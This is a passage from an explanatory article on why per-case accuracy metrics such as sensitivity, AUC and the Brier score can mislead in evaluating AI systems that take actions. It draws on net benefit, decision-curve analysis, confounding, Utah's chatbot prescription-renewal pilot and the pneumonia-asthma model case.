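# Why diagnostic accuracy metrics can mislead when evaluating AI systems that take actions

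## What do diagnostic accuracy metrics measure, and what changes when a system acts?

Diagnostic accuracy metrics describe how well a test, a person or a computer model distinguishes cases that have some condition from cases that do not. The best known are sensitivity, specificity and the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Medical researchers use them to evaluate blood tests, scans and risk scores, and AI developers use them for almost any system that sorts things into classes. To compute any of them, an evaluator gathers cases with known answers, compares the system's output with the right answer in each case, and averages over the cases. A score computed this way is called a per-case accuracy metric.

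Per-case accuracy metrics suit a system whose work ends with its answer. A growing number of AI systems also take actions, such as renewing a prescription, adjusting a dose or editing a company's code. The value of such a system depends on what happens to the patient or the code afterward, which these metrics don't measure. So a system can score well and still do harm, and the less accurate of two systems can be the better one to use.

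### The two-by-two table

Suppose a hospital tries two models, A and B, on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Each model labels every patient ill or healthy. For each model, evaluators count how many ill and healthy patients received each label and put the four counts in a two-by-two table, called a confusion matrix.

| | Ill (100 patients) | Healthy (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
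| Model A: labelled ill | 90 true positives | 180 false positives |
| Model A: labelled healthy | 10 false negatives | 720 true negatives |
| Model B: labelled ill | 60 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Model B: labelled healthy | 40 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the model labels ill: 90% for A and 60% for B. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy: 80% for A and 95% for B. Both are calculated from patients whose true condition is known, but a doctor seeing a patient has only the label and needs to know how likely it is to be right. The *positive predictive value*, the share of patients labelled ill who are ill, is 33% for A (90 of 270) and 57% for B (60 of 105). The *negative predictive value*, the share of patients labelled healthy who are healthy, is 98.6% for A and 95.5% for B. *Performance evaluation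 of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls the predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity.

A drawback of predictive values, which Columbia Public Health's *Risk Prediction* stresses, is that they change with prevalence (how common the disease is). If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, model A would find 9 of them and raise 198 false alarms. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but its positive predictive value would be about 4%.

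*Accuracy* in the narrow sense is the share of all patients who get the right label. Model A scores 81% and model B 91.5%. A rule that calls everyone healthy scores 90%, which beats model A without finding a single ill patient, and the rule scores even higher when the disease is rarer. Model B scores higher than A because it raises 135 fewer false alarms, although it also misses 30 more patients. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed patient as equally bad, which they rarely are. In Columbia Public Health's example, a woman whose breast cancer goes unnoticed may go untreated, while a false alarm more often means an unnecessary biopsy without complications. Net benefit is a score that accounts for this difference by weighing the two kinds of error against each other.

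### AUC and calibration

Most models output a score instead of a label, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. The AUC does not depend on that cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The 100 ill and 900 healthy patients make 90,000 such pairs. A model that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If A and B supplied only labels, many pairs would tie, and A's AUC would be 0.85 and B's 0.775, the reverse of their order by accuracy. But A and B might be one model with two different cut-offs, in which case the AUC calculated from its scores would be the same for both and could not help anyone choose between them.

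The AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%, which would weigh against the more extensive operation she needs. Checking *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal the error.

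ADNEX had a milder version of the fault, in that the number of women with cancer was 23% higher than its probabilities predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the AUC did not change and sensitivity rose, but accuracy at the usual 10% cut-off fell because the higher estimates put more women with benign tumours above it.

The metrics still measure what they are meant to measure. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider the AUC misleading, even for rare diseases, because it properly measures ranking. But they reject the conclusion that a model with good statistics can therefore guide decisions about surgery. There is no AUC above which a model becomes useful. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) had made the same criticism of sensitivity and specificity in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, noting that it is not clear how high either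 must be to justify using a test on patients.

### What the metrics take for granted

People who report a sensitivity or an AUC rely on assumptions they usually don't state. One is that each case has a right answer, fixed before the system runs. A pathologist can settle whether a tumour was malignant, but there is no equivalent way to settle whether a doctor should have renewed a prescription or whether a programmer fixed a bug the right way, because several answers may be acceptable and experts disagree about them.

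The averaging also assumes that cases do not affect one another, a condition statisticians call no interference. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, give vaccination as an example where it can fail, because one person's injection lowers the risk to the neighbours. The condition is also doubtful in ordinary hospital care. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) notes that doctors' decisions for one patient often influence the treatments and outcomes that follow. Interference is normal for a software agent, because an edit for one task changes the code that the next task starts from.

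Accuracy metrics also don't measure what people do with the output. Model A has 90 true positives whether the hospital cures all 90 patients or never calls them. This is harmless as long as everyone reads the score as a description of labels, but it matters once a label triggers a treatment, and more so when the model predicts a future outcome. A patient's risk of a heart attack is not fully defined until someone specifies the treatment she will be on. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) therefore argues that decision support needs predictions of the outcome under each option that doctor and patient are considering, and that producing them is no longer a purely predictive task.

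### Policies and their consequences

Researchers describe what a system does to the world in different terms, mostly from causal statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for reward. A pilot that Utah launched in January 2026 can illustrate them. It lets residents renew prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews the drug or passes the patient to a doctor.

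A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a policy as a series of decision rules, one per action, each of which selects the action based on the situation at that point. Medical statisticians call a policy for giving a patient a series of treatments a dynamic treatment regime. People also follow policies, and a clinic's habits amount to one even if nobody wrote them down.

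Each request has two *potential outcomes*: how the patient fares over the next year if the chatbot renews the drug, and how she fares if a doctor sees her first. The *treatment effect* of the visit is the difference between them. Only one outcome ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference, and there is no answer key to grade against. For this reason, *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) calls estimating this effect fundamentally different from standard prediction. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) gives the example of an algorithm that may identify patients with severe heart failure but provide no information about whether a transplant is their best option.

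Comparing people who saw a doctor with people who did not can give a badly misleading estimate of the visit's effect. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are frail and 800 are robust. A visit cuts a frail patient's chance of a hospital admission within the year from 30% to 20%, and a robust patient's from 5% to 2.5%. The clinic sends 180 of the frail patients and 80 of the robust ones to a doctor. Of these 260 people, 38 end up in hospital, nearly 15%. Of the 740 who skip the visit, 42 do, which is under 6%. In the records, seeing a doctor appears to raise the risk of admission, although it lowers the risk for both groups. This happens because frailty made both the visit and the admission more likely. When a common cause makes an action look better or worse than it is, the distortion is called *confounding*.

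The same figures can be used to compare policies. The clinic's present policy leads to 80 admissions and takes 260 visits. Sending every frail patient and no robust one would also lead to 80 admissions, but with only 200 visits. Sending everyone would reduce admissions to 60 and take 1,000 visits. *Policy value* is the average total benefit of following a policy, minus its harm and cost. Which of these policies is best depends on the harm and cost of each admission and visit, which a score for how well the clinic spots frailty does not measure. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that individualising cancer treatment changes the treatment policy, so a prediction model's value lies in how that change affects patients, however well the model predicted under the old policy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling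 prophecies*, that accuracy in a validation study does not determine whether the change is an improvement.

Real patients also come back. A renewal in March affects the state in which the patient turns up in June. The whole sequence of situations, actions and results, over a hospital stay or a year of renewals, is a *trajectory*, and policy value belongs to trajectories. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) writes the value of a policy *d* as

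$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}_d[Y_1 + Y_2 + \dots + Y_T]$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome after the *t*-th of *T* treatments, with higher numbers better. The subscript on the E carries most of the difficulty. It means that the average runs over the trajectories that would arise if treatment followed *d*, whereas the existing records come from whatever policy the doctors followed at the time. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to bridge that gap.

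The same terms apply to software. Suppose a company has an AI agent repair bugs. The agent's policy is how it picks its next command, given the code and the error messages so far. One potential outcome is the state of the product next week if the agent installs its repair now, and another is its state if the agent asks an engineer first. If managers give the agent the easy bugs and keep the hard ones for staff, the agent's repairs may cause fewer failures than the engineers' because its bugs were easier, so difficulty confounds the comparison. The trajectory is the full run of commands from bug report to finished repair. Its value counts the bugs fixed, minus the failures, the lost data and the computing bill. If 19 of the agent's 20 commands match what an engineer would have typed and the twentieth deletes the customer database, the run still scores 95% on a per-case accuracy metric.

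### Labelling, advising and acting

How much an evaluator needs to measure beyond diagnostic accuracy depends on what happens between the system's output and its effects. A labeling system only reports a finding. An advisory system proposes an action to a person who can refuse it, and an autonomous system carries the action out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The framework lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the fourth level. The concern is justified, because a doctor who approves everything an advisory system proposes makes it autonomous in practice, even if it is documented as advisory.

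Doctronic's system is moving from advising to acting. In the first phase of its Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner authorises every prescription renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medicines without human review, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

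Doctronic compared its AI's treatment plans with those of physicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported a match rate of 99.2%. Utah officials told Medical Economics (2026) that this per-case analysis informed their decision to let the AI renew long-term prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the AI and the clinicians agreed on the diagnosis in only four out of five cases. Urgent care also differs from renewing long-term prescriptions, and the match rate does not measure what happened to the patients.

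Results from the pilot's first five months are closer to a measure of the task itself. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 91% is a positive predictive value that uses a doctor's opinion as the correct answer, and doctors' opinions vary. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share in which at least one of the two found renewal appropriate was 97%. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a respectable result for an adviser, but it also means that a disagreement between the AI and a physician no longer shows which of them was wrong.

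About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were planned for later phases. The American College of Physicians wrote in a joint letter to the chair of the state's medical licensing board that a doctor may notice a worsening condition when a patient requests a refill. The patient can lose that chance even when a renewal is right on everything the chatbot collected, and agreement rates can easily miss this loss.

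Even if the doctors came to agree with every decision the AI made, Utah would still not know how the harm of a wrong renewal compares with the burden of a needless referral, or whether patients who renew by chatbot end up healthier than they otherwise would. It would also not know how far to trust next year's records, because fewer visits to doctors mean fewer chances to record that something has gone wrong. And it would have no figure for the combined effect of repeated renewals on a patient who takes four drugs for five years, when each renewal starts from the results of the one before and small errors may cancel out or accumulate.

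## How can a score count the costs of different errors?

Deciding how much worse a wrong renewal is than a needless visit means judging what matters to patients, so more data on how often doctors agree with Utah's chatbot won't settle the question. Once someone has made that judgement, a score can include it. The usual method in medicine is decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. They wanted it to account for clinical consequences using only the data on which researchers were already testing the model.

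### The threshold probability

Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of being ill and a doctor must decide whether to treat her. There are four possible results, and each has some value, or utility, to the patient: $U_{TP}$ if she is ill and treated, $U_{FN}$ if she is ill and untreated, $U_{FP}$ if she is healthy and treated, and $U_{TN}$ if she is healthy and untreated. Treatment is worth $pU_{TP} + (1-p)U_{FP}$ on average, and leaving her alone is worth $pU_{FN} + (1-p)U_{TN}$. When $p$ is very low it is better to leave her alone, and when $p$ is very high it is better to treat. Somewhere in between the two are worth the same, and that value of $p$ is the *threshold probability*, $p_t$. Millard and colleagues, in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, set the two expressions equal and rearrange them to get

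$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{U_{TN}-U_{FP}}{U_{TP}-U_{FN}}$$

The odds at the threshold equal the harm of treating a healthy patient (a false positive) divided by the benefit of treating an ill one (a true positive). If missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, the odds are 1 to 9 and the threshold is a 10% probability of disease.

In practice, nobody has to put numbers on the four utilities. Vickers and colleagues (2016) suggest asking a urologist how many men he would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If he answers ten, he accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so his threshold is a 10% risk. The urologist in their example answers ten but accepts that others may differ, within limits. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, which is roughly the prevalence among 70-year-olds and close to the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy.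 He also can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries chose thresholds across a wider range, 5% to 40%.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack, where the drug lowers the risk by one percentage point and so does as much good as harm. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

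The same reasoning applies to the Utah pilot, with a doctor's visit as the treatment and an inappropriate renewal as the disease. In about 3% of the renewals that the chatbot recommended, neither reviewing physician found renewal appropriate. If a wrong renewal is 49 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 2%, and it would have been better to send every patient whose renewal the chatbot recommended to a doctor than to renew their prescriptions. If a wrong renewal is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and renewing was the better choice. These ratios are invented, but they show that the same agreement rate can support either policy.

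### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit uses the threshold to put both kinds of error on one scale. For $n$ patients, of whom a model correctly labels $TP$ ill and wrongly labels $FP$ ill,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven ill patients in every hundred with no false alarms. The formula has no separate term for ill patients who are missed, but each one lowers the score by reducing the number of true positives.

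Model A in the last section found 90 of the 100 ill patients and raised 180 false alarms, while model B found 60 and raised 45. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. Model A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.180/9 = 0.070, and model B's is 0.060 − 0.045/9 = 0.055, so A is better, although it is less accurate. At a threshold of 30%, false alarms weigh almost four times as much, and B is better, with a net benefit of 0.041 compared with 0.013 for A.

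The table adds two strategies that need no model: acting on everyone and acting on no one.

| Threshold probability | False alarms that cancel one true positive | Model A | Model B | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.045 | 0.049 | −0.125 | 0 |
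| 30% | 2.3 | 0.013 | 0.041 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.090 | 0.015 | −0.800 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.7 | −0.180 | −0.008 | −1.250 | 0 |

A *decision curve* graphs these figures, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. A doctor looks for the highest line within the range of thresholds that are reasonable for the decision. In this example, acting on everyone is best below about 1.4%, a threshold that might suit a deadly disease with a harmless cure. Model A is best from there to about 18%, where the lines for A and B cross. Model B is best from 18% to about 57%, and acting on no one is best above that.

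A and B supply only labels, so their counts stay the same in every row. With a model that outputs probabilities, the analyst uses the threshold both to weigh false alarms and as the cut-off for classifying someone as ill, so poor calibration lowers net benefit. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44. Dividing its probabilities by 100, the error that did not change the AUC, would put every woman below the cut-off and reduce the net benefit to zero.

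Using a new test can be worse than acting on everyone. In Vickers and colleagues' 2016 example, 25 of 100 candidates for a prostate biopsy have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss three cancers. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 16.4%, against 16.7% for a biopsy in every man, so the hospital would do better to biopsy everyone. The marker is useful only to doctors and patients whose threshold is above about 11%.

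Where acting on everyone is the normal practice, the gain can be easier to express as needless interventions avoided. The analyst calculates this by dividing the difference in net benefit by the odds at the threshold. At a 10% threshold, model A's advantage over acting on everyone is equivalent to 63 fewer needless interventions per 100 patients, after allowing for the patients it misses.

Net benefit can also include the harm of the test. Vickers and colleagues propose asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the doctor would scan 30 patients, the harm of a scan is 1/30, or 0.033, and the analyst subtracts it from the net benefit. If model A needed such a scan and model B did not, A's net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 0.070 to 0.037, below B's 0.055.

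### The costs implied by accuracy, AUC and the Brier score

Accuracy equals net benefit at a threshold of 50% plus the share of patients who are healthy. At that threshold the odds are 1, so one false alarm cancels one true positive. Model B's net benefit is then 0.015, and adding the healthy share, 0.9, gives B's accuracy, 0.915. The same sum for A gives 0.81. Someone who chooses between models by accuracy is therefore implicitly using a threshold of 50%.

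*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy as the special case in which both kinds of error are equally bad. It gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Treatment carries that risk for men with cancer too, so the net harm of missing a cancer is the harm of death minus that of erectile dysfunction. Setting this equal to the harm of unnecessary treatment amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death, a figure few patients would accept for everyone.

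The 50% threshold also explains why ADNEX's accuracy fell when researchers corrected its probabilities. Its net benefit did not fall. At a 10% threshold, each extra cancer found is worth nine extra false alarms, but accuracy weights them equally. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure *proper* if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. Accuracy is not proper at the thresholds doctors normally use, and neither is F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores true negatives.

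Some scores average over many thresholds instead of choosing one, but the weights in that average contain an assumption about costs. Flores and colleagues describe these weights for the AUC, building on earlier work by the statistician David Hand. If a model is calibrated, its AUC reflects its average loss over a range of thresholds, weighted by how often the model gives each score. For a model that gives most patients a risk near 3%, the AUC mainly reflects loss at thresholds near 3%. If another model spreads its scores differently, comparing the two AUCs applies different costs to each model, and neither set of costs comes from a doctor or a patient.

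This is consistent with Van Calster and colleagues' defence of the AUC as a measure of ranking. The AUC becomes a problem when people use it to choose a model for decisions about individual patients. The task is mostly ranking when a hospital must fill a limited number of places, such as intensive-care beds, and doesn't know in advance how many there will be. Flores and colleagues consider the AUC more suitable in that case.

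The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. It is also an average over thresholds. If a false positive carries a loss of $c$ and a false negative a loss of $1-c$, the threshold probability for treatment is $c$. When the model gives a healthy patient a probability $s$, every doctor whose threshold is below $s$ will treat her needlessly, for a loss of $c$. Over all thresholds from 0 to $s$, these losses add up to $s^2/2$, half of her squared error. The same calculation for an ill patient gives $(1-s)^2/2$. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss when every threshold from 0 to 100% counts equally. Log loss, another common score, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%.

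Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to see which scores researchers use. Among papers with a two-class classifier, accuracy was reported in 55.8% of those at the International Conference on Machine Learning and 61.3% of those at a conference on fairness and accountability. At a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% reported the AUC and 33.6% accuracy. The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, but they found the model reliable on accuracy and AUC, so the broad pattern is probably right. Accuracy can be a reasonable choice for a paper that introduces a training method, since the paper may have no particular decision in view and accuracy on a standard data set lets readers compare the method with earlier work. The problem arises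 when a hospital or a company takes such a figure as a reason to use the system.

### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and it is proper, so some medical researchers have used it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that this is a mistake in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

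The main example is cancer that may have spread to the lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly benign operation, but the cancer will return if the surgeon leaves affected nodes behind. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Surgeons would want the more sensitive test, and at a 5% threshold it has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Yet its Brier score, where lower is better, is far worse, at 0.41 against 0.14.

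That gap exaggerates the fault, because it comes from treating a positive result as a probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which reduces the Brier score to the share of wrong labels. Assel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the probabilities that each result implies. The gap narrowed to 0.139 against 0.117, but the specific test still scored better. They also found that, of two badly calibrated models, the one that underestimated risk had the better Brier score, although overestimating risk is safer when a missed case is so serious.

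The Brier score penalises errors by their size, regardless of direction. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) discusses a patient whose true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a prediction of 25% has a slightly worse one, 0.1125. But if the treatment threshold is 5%, the patient needs treatment, and only the second prediction leads to it. Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores between populations. A perfect model scores 0.25 where everyone's risk is 50%, but zero where half the people are certain to fall ill and the other half are certain not to.

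Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but disagree that researchers should give up the Brier score. They think the problem is averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider, and they propose averaging only over plausible ones. For a range of 5% to 20%, the analyst raises every prediction below 5% to 5% and lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%. She then calculates the Brier score, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range.

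Restricting the range changes which of models A and B scores better. With their labels read as probabilities of 0 and 100%, the ordinary Brier score is 0.19 for A and 0.085 for B, so B does much better. Over the range from 5% to 20%, A does better, with a score of 0.063 compared with 0.081 for B. This agrees with the decision curve, on which A leads over nearly all of that range.

Flores and colleagues also reran Assel and colleagues' example with a million simulated patients and report that the restricted score ranks the tests almost as net benefit does at 5%. A hand calculation confirms this for the two lymph-node tests, where the sensitive test now scores better (0.12 against 0.18). The results for the prediction models are less convincing, because the rerun doesn't match the original. The "well calibrated" model gets an ordinary Brier score of 0.17, where Assel and colleagues had 0.139,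 and ranks behind the model that underestimates risk. With a million patients, a proper score should not rank them in that order, so the simulation probably differs from the original in some way.

A second example uses real data on breast cancer risk. Proposed risk thresholds for offering women the preventive drug tamoxifen range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model with emphasis on a 2% threshold. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst of the four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but its loss over the disputed range was about 18% lower than theirs. A clinic choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the model best suited to its decision.

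The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Assel and colleagues still use the Brier score in the early stages of building a model, and both camps want clinicians to specify which thresholds are reasonable. They still disagree about whether to report a curve or a single number. A single number is convenient when a developer must choose one model for many clinics with different thresholds. But the curve is a better guide for a particular decision, because a single number gives every threshold in the range equal weight and hides any point where the models' curves cross. For example, a clinic with a threshold of 19% should prefer model B, even though model A has the better average from 5% to 20%.

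### Why p-values answer a different question

Net benefit is estimated from a sample, so a difference between two models may be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues still advise against making the choice between them depend on statistical significance. In their 2019 guide, they give the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. Past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, with a similar spread. She should take the faster bus even if the difference is not significant, because she has to take one of them and has no reason to prefer the slower.

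A doctor is in the same position. Suppose the hospital had tried A and B on 200 patients instead of 1,000 and found the same proportions, with A flagging everyone B flagged. At the 10% threshold A would still lead by 0.015, but the p-value would be about 0.23, so the difference would not be statistically significant. The doctor still has to decide what to do with the next patient, and A remains the better bet. If she kept to the existing practice until the difference became significant, she would be favouring that practice only because it came first.

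The argument holds only if the estimates are unbiased and the analyst has counted the trouble of switching. Net benefit calculated on the same patients used to build a model will usually be too high, and a small sample makes this worse. Vickers and colleagues accept that statistical significance may help decide which options to consider in the first place, and that confidence intervals can show whether more research is needed. A hospital can reasonably adopt model A today and keep collecting data to find out whether that was the right choice.

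### Assumptions of the method

Net benefit counts every true positive as equally valuable, which Assel and colleagues list among its limitations. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can reverse a conclusion. In its example, two equally large groups of patients have the same threshold, but treatment helps the ill patients in one group more than in the other. Net benefit for the whole population is higher with the model (0.4693) than with treating everyone (0.4667). But average quality of life is slightly higher when everyone is treated, by only 0.01 on a scale of 100, because the model misses more ill patients in the group that treatment helps more.

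Wang and colleagues then test the point on SCORE2, which estimates Europeans' ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. Compared with treating everyone, using SCORE2 at a 3% threshold to decide who gets cholesterol-lowering drugs is slightly worse for men but better for women and better overall. The overall result would reverse if a true positive were worth more than 2.16 times as much in a man as in a woman. Trials of the drugs suggest a ratio of about 1.87, so the result holds, but narrowly. The researchers chose the 3% threshold because it produces this conflict between men and women, which better calibration might remove. They recommend drawing separate curves for the main groups of patients. If the same strategy is best in every group, differences in the value of a true positive cannot change the overall ranking.

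The formula also treats the decision about each patient as independent of the others. Model A is better than B at a 10% threshold only if the hospital can treat all 270 patients whom A flags. If the hospital has only 105 places and fills them at random from A's list, it will treat about 35 ill patients. With model B, which flags exactly 105 patients, it would treat 60. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of places is fixed, the relative cost of the errors no longer affects how the models rank, and the best model is the one that gets the largest number of ill patients into those places.

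A decision curve covers a single decision. The threshold has to account for everything that follows from treating or not treating, including later tests and chances to correct a mistake. This is manageable for a biopsy, but nobody could state a sensible threshold for every step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps, each of which changes the options at the next. The method also assumes that people act on their chosen threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low, and they suggest studying what doctors and patients do once they have the model.

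Finally, the counts of true and false positives come from outcomes recorded under the care patients received. Wang and colleagues note that a model for deciding whether to start a treatment should predict the risk without that treatment. SCORE2's developers did not account for preventive drugs that people began taking during the follow-up period. If a man at high risk took such a drug and it prevented his heart attack, the data would show only that he had no heart attack, so correctly flagging him as high risk would count as a false positive.

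## What happens to accuracy when the prediction changes the treatment?

When a drug prevents a predicted heart attack, the prediction is counted as a false positive. The same problem arises whenever treatment changes the outcome used to judge a prediction. It can affect the training data, because those patients were already receiving care, and it can occur again once doctors act on the model's predictions. As a result, a model's accuracy score can fall as patients do better, or the reverse.

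### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults in American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Among the 30% of test patients whom a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, and no method did much better than the others.

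In the same project, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a rule-based system on the same patients and varied the penalty for labelling someone low risk who then died. When that error counted the same as the opposite one, accuracy was 90%, but almost 10% of the patients labelled low risk died. When it counted 30 times as much, accuracy fell to 45%, but only 1% of those labelled low risk died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in that group, so they would have preferred the less accurate model.

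But a rule-based system in the project also learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that they may also have reached care sooner. None of the 46 findings available to the models recorded whether a patient went to intensive care, so the models could not separate the effect of asthma from that of the treatment.

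The rule correctly described hospital patients. It would have held in the test data too, since the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way, and deleting it would probably have lowered the AUC slightly. It was dangerous only if used as a reason to send someone home. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

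Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails here, and they could not have tested it on their data because every patient was in hospital. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided the missing information, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would have had to stay at home.

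The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they could not inspect a network for other errors of the same kind. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma.

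Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model that lets people read the effect of each finding from a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

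A readable model makes such errors easier to find, but someone still has to recognise them. A doctor will notice if the model shows asthma seeming to protect people from pneumonia. She is less likely to notice if it shows half the true risk from kidney failure, because the graph still slopes the right way. If she redraws the graph for asthma, she has to judge the new value herself, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

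### A success that looks like a failure

The pneumonia models were trained on data that reflected treatments doctors had chosen without them. Once doctors use a model, its predictions change the treatments. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the blood pressure never drops. An evaluator who compares the warnings with what happened will conclude that the model overestimates risk.

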